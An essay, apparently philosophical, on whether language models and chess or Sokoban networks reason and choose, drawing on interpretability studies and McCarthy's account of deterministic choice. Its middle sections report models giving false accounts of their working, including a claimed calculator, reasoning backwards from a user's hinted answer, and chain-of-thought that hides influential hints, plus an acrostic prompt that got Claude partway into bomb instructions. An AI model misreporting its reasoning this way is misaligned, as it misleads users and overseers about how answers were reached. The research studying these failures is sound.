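Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers correctly, but not by the method schools teach. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the size of the answer. It responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another group uses only the last digits. It responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two groups give 95.

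This method is unusual but arithmetically sound. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five identifies the right one. For an estimate of 92, the nearest candidates are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so to predict the year of volume 36, which is 1995, the model in effect has to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. If the model had only memorised that "95" follows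 "36 + 59", that would not explain why it uses the same mechanism in a list of references.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately. Its explanation was therefore false, although its answer was correct and its internal steps followed real relations between numbers.

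### Preparing a rhyme in advance

People often say that a language model only predicts the next word, which correctly describes its output but not how far ahead it calculates. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It could have written a plausible line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They also influenced words in the middle of the line, such as the "like" that introduced a comparison with a hungry rabbit. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model towards "habit". When the researchers inserted "green" instead, the model wrote a different line that led up to that word. They inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of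 cases. The same changes at other points in the text had no such effect.

The researchers found features for a prepared word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always prepare a rhyme. Other studies report comparable look-ahead in networks that play games. These results show that a system that prints one word at a time can have an internal state that concerns a later word, although a rhyme is not a logical relation.

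### Rules that apply to any words

A rule of inference has to work whatever the statements are about. "X or Y, and not X, so Y" is valid for statements about buses and about prime numbers. A model that had learned only which particular words go together could not apply such a rule to words it had never seen together.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of three tokens. In some prompts the third token repeated the first (ABA), and in others it repeated the second (ABB). Each prompt gave two complete groups and an incomplete one for the model to finish. They chose the tokens at random, so the model could not rely on associations between words. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was right 95 per cent of the time.

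They traced this ability to three sets of attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens in each group and mark each one's role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the complete groups to predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers find the token with that role in the unfinished group, and the model outputs it.

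The main test separated a token's role from its identity. Suppose one prompt contains "dax fep dax" and ends with "lim tob", and another contains "fep dax dax" and ends with "tob lim". The right answer to both is "lim", but in the first prompt this is because "lim" comes first in its group, and in the second because it comes second. The researchers copied the activity of the early or middle heads from the second prompt into the first. The model moved towards "tob", as it should if the activity represented the role. If the activity had represented the word "lim", the answer should have stayed the same.

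Removing the heads that had scored highest in these tests soon reduced the probability of a correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to take out almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect. They repeated the copying tests on twelve more models. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models did the task almost perfectly with ten examples, and all of them had the three stages. The older GPT-2 models did it badly and showed no robust sign of the heads that mark roles. The three stages also appeared in letter-sequence puzzles and word analogies, although the word analogies relied on partly different heads.

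These mechanisms are less clean than the symbols in a logic textbook, because the heads that mark roles also keep some information about which token is involved. A simple classifier could still read the rule from their activity with over 98 per cent accuracy on tokens that were not in its training data, so the heads also represent the role in a form that doesn't depend on the token. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the procedure. They pointed out that people's reasoning also depends partly on its subject matter, as experiments by the psychologist Peter Wason showed.

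*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studied how the mechanism develops by training networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few tokens and few rules first relied on simple statistics, and replaced these with symbolic mechanisms only after more training. The same network can therefore rely on surface patterns early in training and on abstract rules later. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the three stages are present and functional well before a model answers accurately. When activity from prompts with more examples was copied into one-example prompts, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 per cent, so a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the mechanism for the right one.

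All of this concerns a small task, noticing that a token repeats, which is much simpler than proving a theorem. The mechanism might contribute little to solving longer problems.

### When the surface of a problem changes

Other researchers looked only at models' answers and found evidence that the models rely on surface patterns. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from a popular set of school arithmetic questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but keeping the reasoning the same. The models' scores varied from version to version and usually fell when the numbers changed.

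The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the models tested, such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

The model subtracted the small kiwis, which suggests that it was responding to a familiar pattern of wording in which a number after "but" usually needs to be subtracted. People can make the same kind of mistake. When French researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, most of them added the numbers. The children could reason about sheep, but they had learned that every number in a school problem is meant to be used.

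*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

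"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written working, and DeepSeek's R1 with the same company's V3, which does not write long working. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini on final answers. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less working, although most of them were well below their length limits.

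Two further findings seem more damaging. When the prompt included the full solution method, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude also made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle but went wrong after about four in a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues think River Crossing problems with more pairs may be rarer on the web. If that explains the difference, the models' success depended on how familiar a puzzle was as well as how hard it was.

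In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models scored zero for not solving it. In Hanoi, some models stopped early and wrote that the pattern continues, and this counted as failure. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and nearly all the answers were right, though he ran too few trials to give firm statistics.

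Marking a long list of moves as simply right or wrong is also severe. If each token is correct with probability p, and nothing corrects a mistake, then

P(all T tokens correct) = p^T.

With p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000, this is just under 37 per cent. A model could have learned the method perfectly and still fail most of the time because of rare errors.

Lawsen is clearly right about the impossible puzzles, but his reply doesn't explain why models failed the three-pair puzzle, which has a solution. The Hanoi program isn't strong evidence of reasoning either, since it is a standard programming exercise that a model may have seen many times. He also concedes that most models failed at sizes well below their output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both disputed tests and attributed the failures partly to the models and partly to the tests. Models still failed at around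 eight disks when they could work through Hanoi in stages, but they solved very large River Crossing problems once the impossible ones were removed.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, generated moves for the seven-disk puzzle without writing out any working. Move 23 put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. More illegal moves followed, and the output ended after move 63 with the claim that every disk had arrived, though the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. The list still looked like a solution, but it no longer had any connection with where the disks were.

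These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general inability to complete a long, exact argument. But they don't show that models now make few mistakes, because a model that can keep trying until the checker accepts its proof doesn't have to get each step right the first time. Any physical reasoner also fails when a problem is long enough, so such a failure doesn't show an inability to reason. A person who can reason about the Tower of Hanoi would probably still fail to recite 1,023 moves from memory.

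Lindsey and colleagues studied a case in which Claude was asked how to make a bomb, with the word "bomb" hidden in the first letters of four words. Claude spelled out the word and began to answer, refusing only after a sentence. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were both active, but nothing had connected them. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb as soon as Claude had spelled the word, it could refuse at once. C. S. Lewis observed that people often miss what follows from their own beliefs, and Claude's failure looks like a mechanical version of that.

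### Does the written working show how the model got its answer?

The steps a reasoning model writes out do not always match what happened inside it, as the account of carrying the 1 shows. In one of three further cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and its internal steps matched its written ones. It found the square root of 64 and used the result. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of any real calculation.

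In the remaining case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. (With the angle in radians, it is about 0.755.) The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written working changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model still gave the square root of 64 as 8 after they changed a similar hint.

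This is Donald Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it. The written steps offer a justification, but the user's hint produced the number in them. The examples are artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find, but other tests suggest that the problem is common. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

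People also give false accounts of their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. A false explanation is poor evidence about the reasoning behind a choice, but it doesn't show that no reasoning took place, in a person or in a model.

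However, a model's written working can help produce its answer, because each token the model prints becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model writes 0.8 on one line and multiplies it by 5 on the next, the written 0.8 helps cause the result, even if the model got the 0.8 from the hint. Working can therefore contribute to the answer and still mislead the reader about where the answer came from.

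### What a model is ready to put into words

A language model may be able to report some of its internal states but not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) tried to find a way to tell in advance which are which. Global workspace theory comes from neuroscience. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work without our being aware of it, and a small part of that work becomes available to many systems at once, so that we can talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

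The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the effect of an internal state on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it does. The researchers call the set of these states the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, note in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers.

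States in the J-space carry the intermediate steps of reasoning that the model does not write down. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once a state for France is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This adds to the Texas result by showing that one state can supply several different calculations, much as a single belief can be a premise in many arguments. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still converse normally, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost its more complex abilities.

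If this is right, a model can produce a lot of fluent text without the states it uses for reasoning. That would explain why both sides in the dispute can find good examples. It would also make the false account of 36 + 59 less surprising, since a model can't report many of the states it uses. People outside Anthropic need to check the study, because the company was examining its own model with its own tools. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is only partly an outside check, because they wrote it after several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, when the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

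### From making a difference to understanding

The case against the machine relies on the premise that earlier states and a rule always determine its output. They did in the Dallas example, but the answer depended on a state that carried the information that Dallas is in Texas. Experiments of this kind can show which relations in a problem a model represents, meaning that it has states that vary with them, and whether those states affect the answer. For some problems in some models they do, but for others, such as the one about the number of kiwis, the evidence suggests that the answer depends on a pattern in the wording.

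A defender of the argument can reply that a system can carry information about a relation without grasping it. The bus machine supports this reply. If someone holds one of its relays open with a finger, its answer changes just as the logic predicts, but hardly anyone would say that the machine understands lorries. So a successful intervention is not enough to prove understanding, however large the model.

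Researchers call a group of features "Texas" because of the texts that activate it and the effects of changing it, but somebody else could label it "whatever has Austin as its capital". The swap with California can't be used to tell which label is right, because both predict "Sacramento". A question about the governor of Texas or its neighbouring states might separate them, and each further test narrows the range of labels that fit. But even if a state passes every test, whether it means Texas or only behaves as if it did depends on what gives a state its meaning, and the theories of causal role and of learned purpose differ on that.

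Experiments can still provide much of the evidence those theories require. They can show whether training strengthened a mechanism because it led to correct answers, and whether a model stops drawing a conclusion when a premise is removed. But they cannot settle whether a model understands for someone who thinks understanding is a conscious experience of one thing following from another. That person can accept every result about Texas, rhymes and the J-space without accepting that models understand, because the researchers altered states and recorded outputs, and neither is an experience.

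## When does a deterministic process count as making a choice?

Before Claude wrote the line of verse that ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Whether the model chose between them depends on what choosing requires. On List's account, a decision requires several options, an evaluation of them in light of some goal, and an action based on that evaluation. It is harder to say when a mechanism meets these conditions. A thermostat turns the heating on or leaves it off, and a river takes one channel to the sea rather than another, but few people would say that either makes a choice.

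One approach is to look inside the system for a process that compares options. Another is to ask whether we can explain what the system does without describing it as choosing. The two approaches lead to different conclusions about whether an ordinary chess program makes choices.

### McCarthy's two-part mechanism

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, bases choice on how a system works internally. He divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. The first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. The second decides which result is preferable and carries out the action that leads to it. Both parts can be deterministic. A system that goes directly from its situation to an action, without comparing results, has no free will in McCarthy's sense.

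"Choice" is probably a better term than "free will" for the mechanism McCarthy describes. His version doesn't require a system to know that it has choices or to be able to talk about them, and he leaves praise and blame for a richer theory. He recommends that philosophers start with the simplest case, as AI researchers do.

He states the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In this language, Result(e, s) is the situation that would follow if event e happened in situation s. A theory that contains only statements about Result is non-deterministic, because it gives an outcome for each event that might happen without saying which one does. McCarthy therefore adds Occurs(e, s), which means that e does happen in s:

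Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)

If an actor has two possible actions, a1 and a2, two more formulas settle what the actor does:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

The actor does whatever Choose selects, which is a1 if the actor prefers the situation a1 would lead to, and a2 otherwise.

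McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. In situation S0, John can do A1, which leads to S1, or A2, which leads to S2. He would have $2 million in S1 and $1 million in S2. The rest is a short deduction:

1. John's wealth in S1 is greater than his wealth in S2.
2. John prefers any situation in which he has more wealth, so he prefers S1 to S2.
3. Choose(John, A1, A2, S0) is therefore A1.
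4. So John does A1 in S0.

John's mechanism is deterministic, and if the two sums were swapped, he would do A2. To work out what to do, the mechanism uses a non-deterministic theory with a branch for each action, and the deduction refers to S2 even though that situation never occurs. McCarthy thinks people have a sensation of free will because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options. The situations in the theory don't have to be complete states of the world. Each of John's contains only the amount of money he would have.

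Calling A2 possible may seem odd when John was always going to do A1. McCarthy (2000) had already defined "can" exactly in an earlier paper, using three small machines that send one another signals. Machine 2 keeps a running total, which starts at 0. Machine 1 adds 2 to the total at the first tick and 1 at every later tick. Machine 3 could also add to the total, but it always adds 0. So the total goes from 0 to 2 and is never 1.

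McCarthy works out what machine 1 can do by disconnecting its output and considering every signal that could arrive along the wire instead. A signal of 1 at the first tick would make the total 1, so he concludes that machine 1 can bring the total to 1 but won't. Machine 3 can't bring the total to 1, because machine 1's first signal takes the total past 1 whatever machine 3 sends.

In this sense, what a machine can do depends on its place in the system and not on the internal process that determines its output. McCarthy thinks this is roughly the right sense for a robot deciding what to do, because the robot has not yet worked out what it will do. For people, this sense sometimes counts too many things as possible. If we make the cut at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him over it. If we make the cut at the nerves that lead to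 his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. McCarthy thinks several senses of "can" are useful and that nobody should look for a single best one.

### Two programs that play the same moves

One program might play noughts and crosses by looking ahead, working out for each free square how the opponent could reply and how the game would end. Another might look up the best move in a table of the game's 5,478 possible positions. The two could play identically in every game. McCarthy holds that only the program that looks ahead has free will in his sense, so a system's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it chooses.

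McCarthy mentions Ken Thompson's chess programs, which play endings with five or fewer pieces from a table. A computer compared moves and their results when it compiled the table by working backwards from finished games, but the program that reads the table doesn't repeat the comparison. McCarthy says practice often has the same effect on people, because it replaces comparison with an automatic response. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has probably not compared braking with driving on.

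If the rules changed so that a player who completes a line loses, a programmer could swap the scores for winning and losing in the program that looks ahead, and it would play the new game correctly. The other program would need a new table. So the comparison affects what the program would do in other circumstances, even if it doesn't affect the moves in the original game.

Gary Drescher, another AI researcher, makes a similar distinction between choice machines and situation-action machines. A description on ArtsJournal compares a situation-action machine to a person who carries a list of rules in a wallet and, when an important decision comes up, obeys the rule for that situation without knowing why. A choice machine works out what would probably happen after each action it could take, and acts on how much it values each outcome. A blink is a situation-action response. McCarthy contrasts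 blinking with what an animal does when it weighs the advantages of going through some bushes against the danger of getting hit in the eye.

Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) argues that free choice arises from deterministic mechanisms. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher imagines a simulated world in which the program fixes everything that will happen. An agent in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, gives the fruit a positive value and the fall a negative one, and moves right.

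Drescher argues that an agent can really choose even if the outcome was already fixed, just as a computer really adds a list of numbers even though the total was already fixed. This seems right as far as it goes. The agent goes right because it compares the outcomes, so the comparison is part of what fixes the result. An agent that skipped the comparison because it believed nothing could change what was going to happen would sometimes walk off the cliff.

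### What the comparison has to be about

Anna Salamon, who has written about how to design artificial agents, uses the term "could/should agent" for a system that has a list of actions it could take and an estimate of what each would be worth, and that takes the action with the highest estimate. Her examples include people, some animals, game-playing programs and scheduling software. She points out that evolution, rivers and thermostats change the world in particular ways without any such list.

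She also notes that this definition allows a made-up list and made-up estimates. A program could give each legal chess move a random score and play the highest. It would meet the definition, but its scores would have nothing to do with what the moves would lead to. For a choice to be made for a reason, the estimates have to depend on the likely results of the actions, much as the depot computer's "late" had to depend on subtracting the times.

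Critics of Salamon's distinction have asked whether it excludes anything. A planet could go somewhere else if other bodies had different positions and masses, so perhaps planets have options too. *Decision theory an outline of some upcoming posts*, a discussion of her proposal, includes the reply that we have to look at a system's internal workings. A planet does no computation that anyone could interpret as evaluating several possible outputs. Its alternative paths exist only in the astronomer's description, whereas a chess program stores a list of moves and a score for each.

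This is a good answer, but it works only if we can tell which internal states stand for options. That is easy in a chess program because we know the programmer's purpose, but it takes experiments in an animal or a trained network.

### How to test an ape

McCarthy proposes such an experiment for apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf in that direction. A baffle then deflects the prize either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, so it could work out where the prize would go. But with only one baffle, it might instead learn a simple rule for which way to move the lever based on the baffle's position.

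McCarthy therefore suggests six baffles, which an experimenter or a program sets at random for each trial. Since each baffle has two positions, there are 2^6 = 64 settings. The ape trains on 32 of them and then faces the other 32. If it gets these right without more trial and error, McCarthy thinks we could reasonably conclude that it can predict the bounces. An ape that guessed would get all 32 right only about once in four billion attempts.

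A more serious possibility is that the ape uses a shortcut instead of following the prize. If the last baffle alone determines who gets the prize, the ape needs to look only at that one. If each baffle turned to the left reverses the prize's direction, the ape could succeed by registering whether the number of left-turned baffles is odd or even. New settings rule out a memorised table, but they don't rule out every shortcut. The experimenter would have to choose an arrangement in which shortcuts were harder to learn than the bounces.

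McCarthy described brain activity that would persuade him that a frog had compared two flies before catching one. Suppose that an area of the frog's brain responds to the taste of a fly in its mouth, differently for different kinds of fly, and responds in the same way but weakly when the frog only sees a fly. If a frog that saw two flies activated the taste of each in turn, and then consistently caught one or the other depending on the taste, McCarthy would accept that it had compared them. He doubted that frogs do this, and thought that animals almost never compare consequences, but he reports that Daniel Dennett told him of experiments suggesting that apes sometimes do.

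### The intentional stance

Dennett's own test begins with how we explain and predict a thing's behavior. From the early 1970s he distinguished three ways of doing this, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we use the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it wants, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

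One of Dennett's main examples was a chess computer. A player can't follow its circuits and may know nothing about its program, so she predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position. If she leaves her queen undefended, she expects the computer to take it. As List quotes him, Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way.

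List thinks Dennett makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. List treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't give them the ability.

### Does a chess program choose?

List applies his test to a computer that considers every legal move and makes the one that scores highest on its objective function, the formula that encodes its goal. He finds it counterintuitive that such a program might have free will, and he argues that we can describe it without mentioning choice. Its possible states are the positions on the board, and a fixed rule takes each position to exactly one next position. Since this description explains the program's behaviour just as well, he thinks that if we say the program chooses, we credit it with richer capacities than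 it plausibly has. He says the same about the thermostat.

McCarthy looks at the same kind of program and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the earlier paper he says that a car has no free will, a chess program has a minimal kind and a human being has a lot. The program has some because it lists the moves, tries each one, scores it and plays the best. A human player does more, comparing the consequences in detail and not only their scores. A human can also think about the whole set of moves at once, and tries to leave the opponent "cramped", with few moves that aren't disastrous.

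List's alternative description relies on a rule that nobody can write out position by position, because chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. In practice, we have to specify the rule by saying that the program makes the move its objective function rates highest, which again involves comparing moves. List acknowledges in a footnote that someone might say he has not really eliminated the choice.

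Even a complete list of positions and moves would not show that the program makes no comparison, because the same list fits both noughts and crosses programs and only one of them compares moves. List himself treats intentional explanation only as evidence of what a system is like, and the program's code is better evidence of how it selects a move.

List has a stronger case about capacities beyond choosing moves. The chess program has only one goal, has no information about anything but chess, and can't decide to let a child win. If "free will" suggests broader abilities than this, it is a misleading name for what the program has. Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask only whether the program chooses its moves, because it meets every requirement of List's own account of decision.

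McCarthy's test has drawbacks of its own. It counts greedy John as making choices, although anyone could program him in a few lines, and McCarthy accepts this. It also excludes much of what people do. By this test, a driver who brakes from habit has made no choice, although we would normally say she was in control of the car. List allows evaluation to be fast and instinctive, so he can include more of these cases. McCarthy's test is also hard to apply to anything whose workings we can't inspect.

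The explanatory test can be applied from the outside, which is how we usually have to judge other people. It also explains why we readily say that a company has decided to close a factory. Its main drawback is that the answer can depend on who needs the explanation. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can compute a chess program's next move from its electronics. Somebody with a copy of the program could find the move by running it on another computer. An ordinary chess player may be able to rule out the disastrous moves but not say which of two others the program will make. Unlike the Martians, the chess player has to think of the program as having options.

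List's view that agency is real and not a matter of interpretation is meant to avoid this result. But he also says that we could ascribe free will to an AI system if it were so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible. What is feasible for the Martians may not be feasible for us, so his test could lead them and us to different conclusions about the same machine. One of us would then have to be mistaken, and we couldn't use the test to determine who.

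### Chess networks without search

McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program must have at least his simple kind of free will. In 2005, every program for the full game looked ahead. Lookup tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, but no table could cover the whole game. Since 2005, however, researchers have trained networks that play well without any search outside the network, so whether the conjecture holds now depends on what happens inside them.

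In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers on 10 million chess games. Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches ahead, supplied about 15 billion move evaluations. Given a position and a legal move, the network estimates how good the move is, and a short program plays the move with the highest estimate. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the system reached a rating of 2895, about the level of a grandmaster.

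This network compares moves, but nothing in its design requires it to work out the position each move would produce. McCarthy considered a version of his formula that fits this network, in which an actor prefers one action to another directly. He doubted it because he couldn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except through preferences between their results. The network's preferences came from Stockfish, which had looked at the results. The network may have absorbed those preferences as a very large set of rules of thumb, or it may have learned to look ahead itself.

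*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates this possibility in a similar network. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. The researchers removed the search and studied only the network, which processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. The network has 15 layers and 109 million adjustable numbers, and it was trained on the results of searches by an earlier version. Without search, it still plays at a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

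"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the chess network Leela considers future moves when it chooses its next one. The test puzzles came from a set of 900,000, each with a single winning move. Removing the puzzles that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong left about 22,500 that were likely to need look-ahead. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move to h4 before it plays the knight move.

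Leela processes each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could look for this information on particular squares. They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied Leela's internal activity for one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the activity for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower the move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Leaving out the square of the first move and the one the researchers had changed, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower the probability from 50 to about 37 per cent.

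The researchers also found one way this information reaches the decision. One attention head often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When they set that one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. When the researchers blocked those heads that carried information about what the piece would do after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles.

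Finally, they trained a simple classifier to identify the third move's destination from Leela's internal activity, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of classifier reached only 15 per cent on a network with random connections, so most of the information must have come from Leela's training.

These results are good evidence that Leela represents the future moves in a line of play and uses them. They don't show that it chooses in McCarthy's sense, which requires considering more than one option, as Greedy John has to consider both S1 and S2. Jenner and colleagues studied one line at a time and didn't test whether Leela compares several.

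### Comparing two lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for signs that the chess network Leela compares alternative continuations. He collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good continuations a probability of about one half. When he disturbed the network's activity on the square of one continuation's first move, Leela became more likely to play the other. Disturbing the square of that continuation's third move often had the same effect.

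Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens one move tends to strengthen its rival. The result for the third move is more informative, because that square matters only if the player has already made the first move and the opponent has replied. Leela's support for each option therefore depends partly on the moves that would follow it, and the option with more support becomes the more likely move, which is close to what McCarthy's two formulas describe.

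Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. These traces became much weaker with distance, and a classifier could identify the seventh move's square only slightly better from Leela than from a random network. Leela seemed to use similar mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves, but their strength depended on the pattern of squares and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Classifiers could also find information about the squares of the opponent's replies, but disturbing those squares had no significant direct effect when they were separate from the player's own. This is a little surprising, since human players who look ahead spend much of their time on what the opponent will do.

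Cruz says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The line between them may not be sharp. A mechanism that favours a present move because it recognises a pattern in the squares of future moves is matching patterns, but those patterns concern the results of actions. McCarthy's test requires only that the system works out results and acts on a comparison of them, by any process. A stronger reason for caution is that both studies used puzzles selected to make look-ahead likely, so they can't show how often Leela relies on it in an ordinary game.

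Even when Leela does look ahead, it may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela at first finds the right move but ends up giving it little probability. It repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles to see whether the look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and then been overridden. It concluded, as its subtitle states, that learned priors, which are general tendencies to favour some moves over others, override look-ahead. People do something similar when they foresee what a second drink will lead to but have it anyway out of habit. So a system that has the mechanism for choosing can still act in ways that are not choices.

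### An agent that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, which makes Sokoban a good test of planning. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by trial and error. They gave the network no model of how the warehouse responds to its moves and no search procedure, yet it solved more puzzles when they let it compute for a few extra steps before it moved.

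In a study published in 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from this agent's internal activity, for each square of the warehouse, which way the agent would step next and which way it would push a box. Together these predictions formed a map of a route the agent had not yet taken. The map became more accurate as the agent ran for longer. In some puzzles it first showed a short route that wouldn't work and then changed to a longer one that would.

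To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers altered its internal activity to represent a different route, and the agent tended to follow the new one. They also found that the plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra steps. They compared the agent's method to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time.

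The Sokoban agent fits McCarthy's description better than Leela does in one respect, because it can form a plan, abandon it and form another before it moves, while Leela has to reach its answer in a single pass through 15 layers. Nobody programmed either system to consider alternatives. Training strengthened whatever produced good moves, and in both cases this included working out where moves would lead. McCarthy expected this because he thought fixed responses to situations would take a machine only so far.

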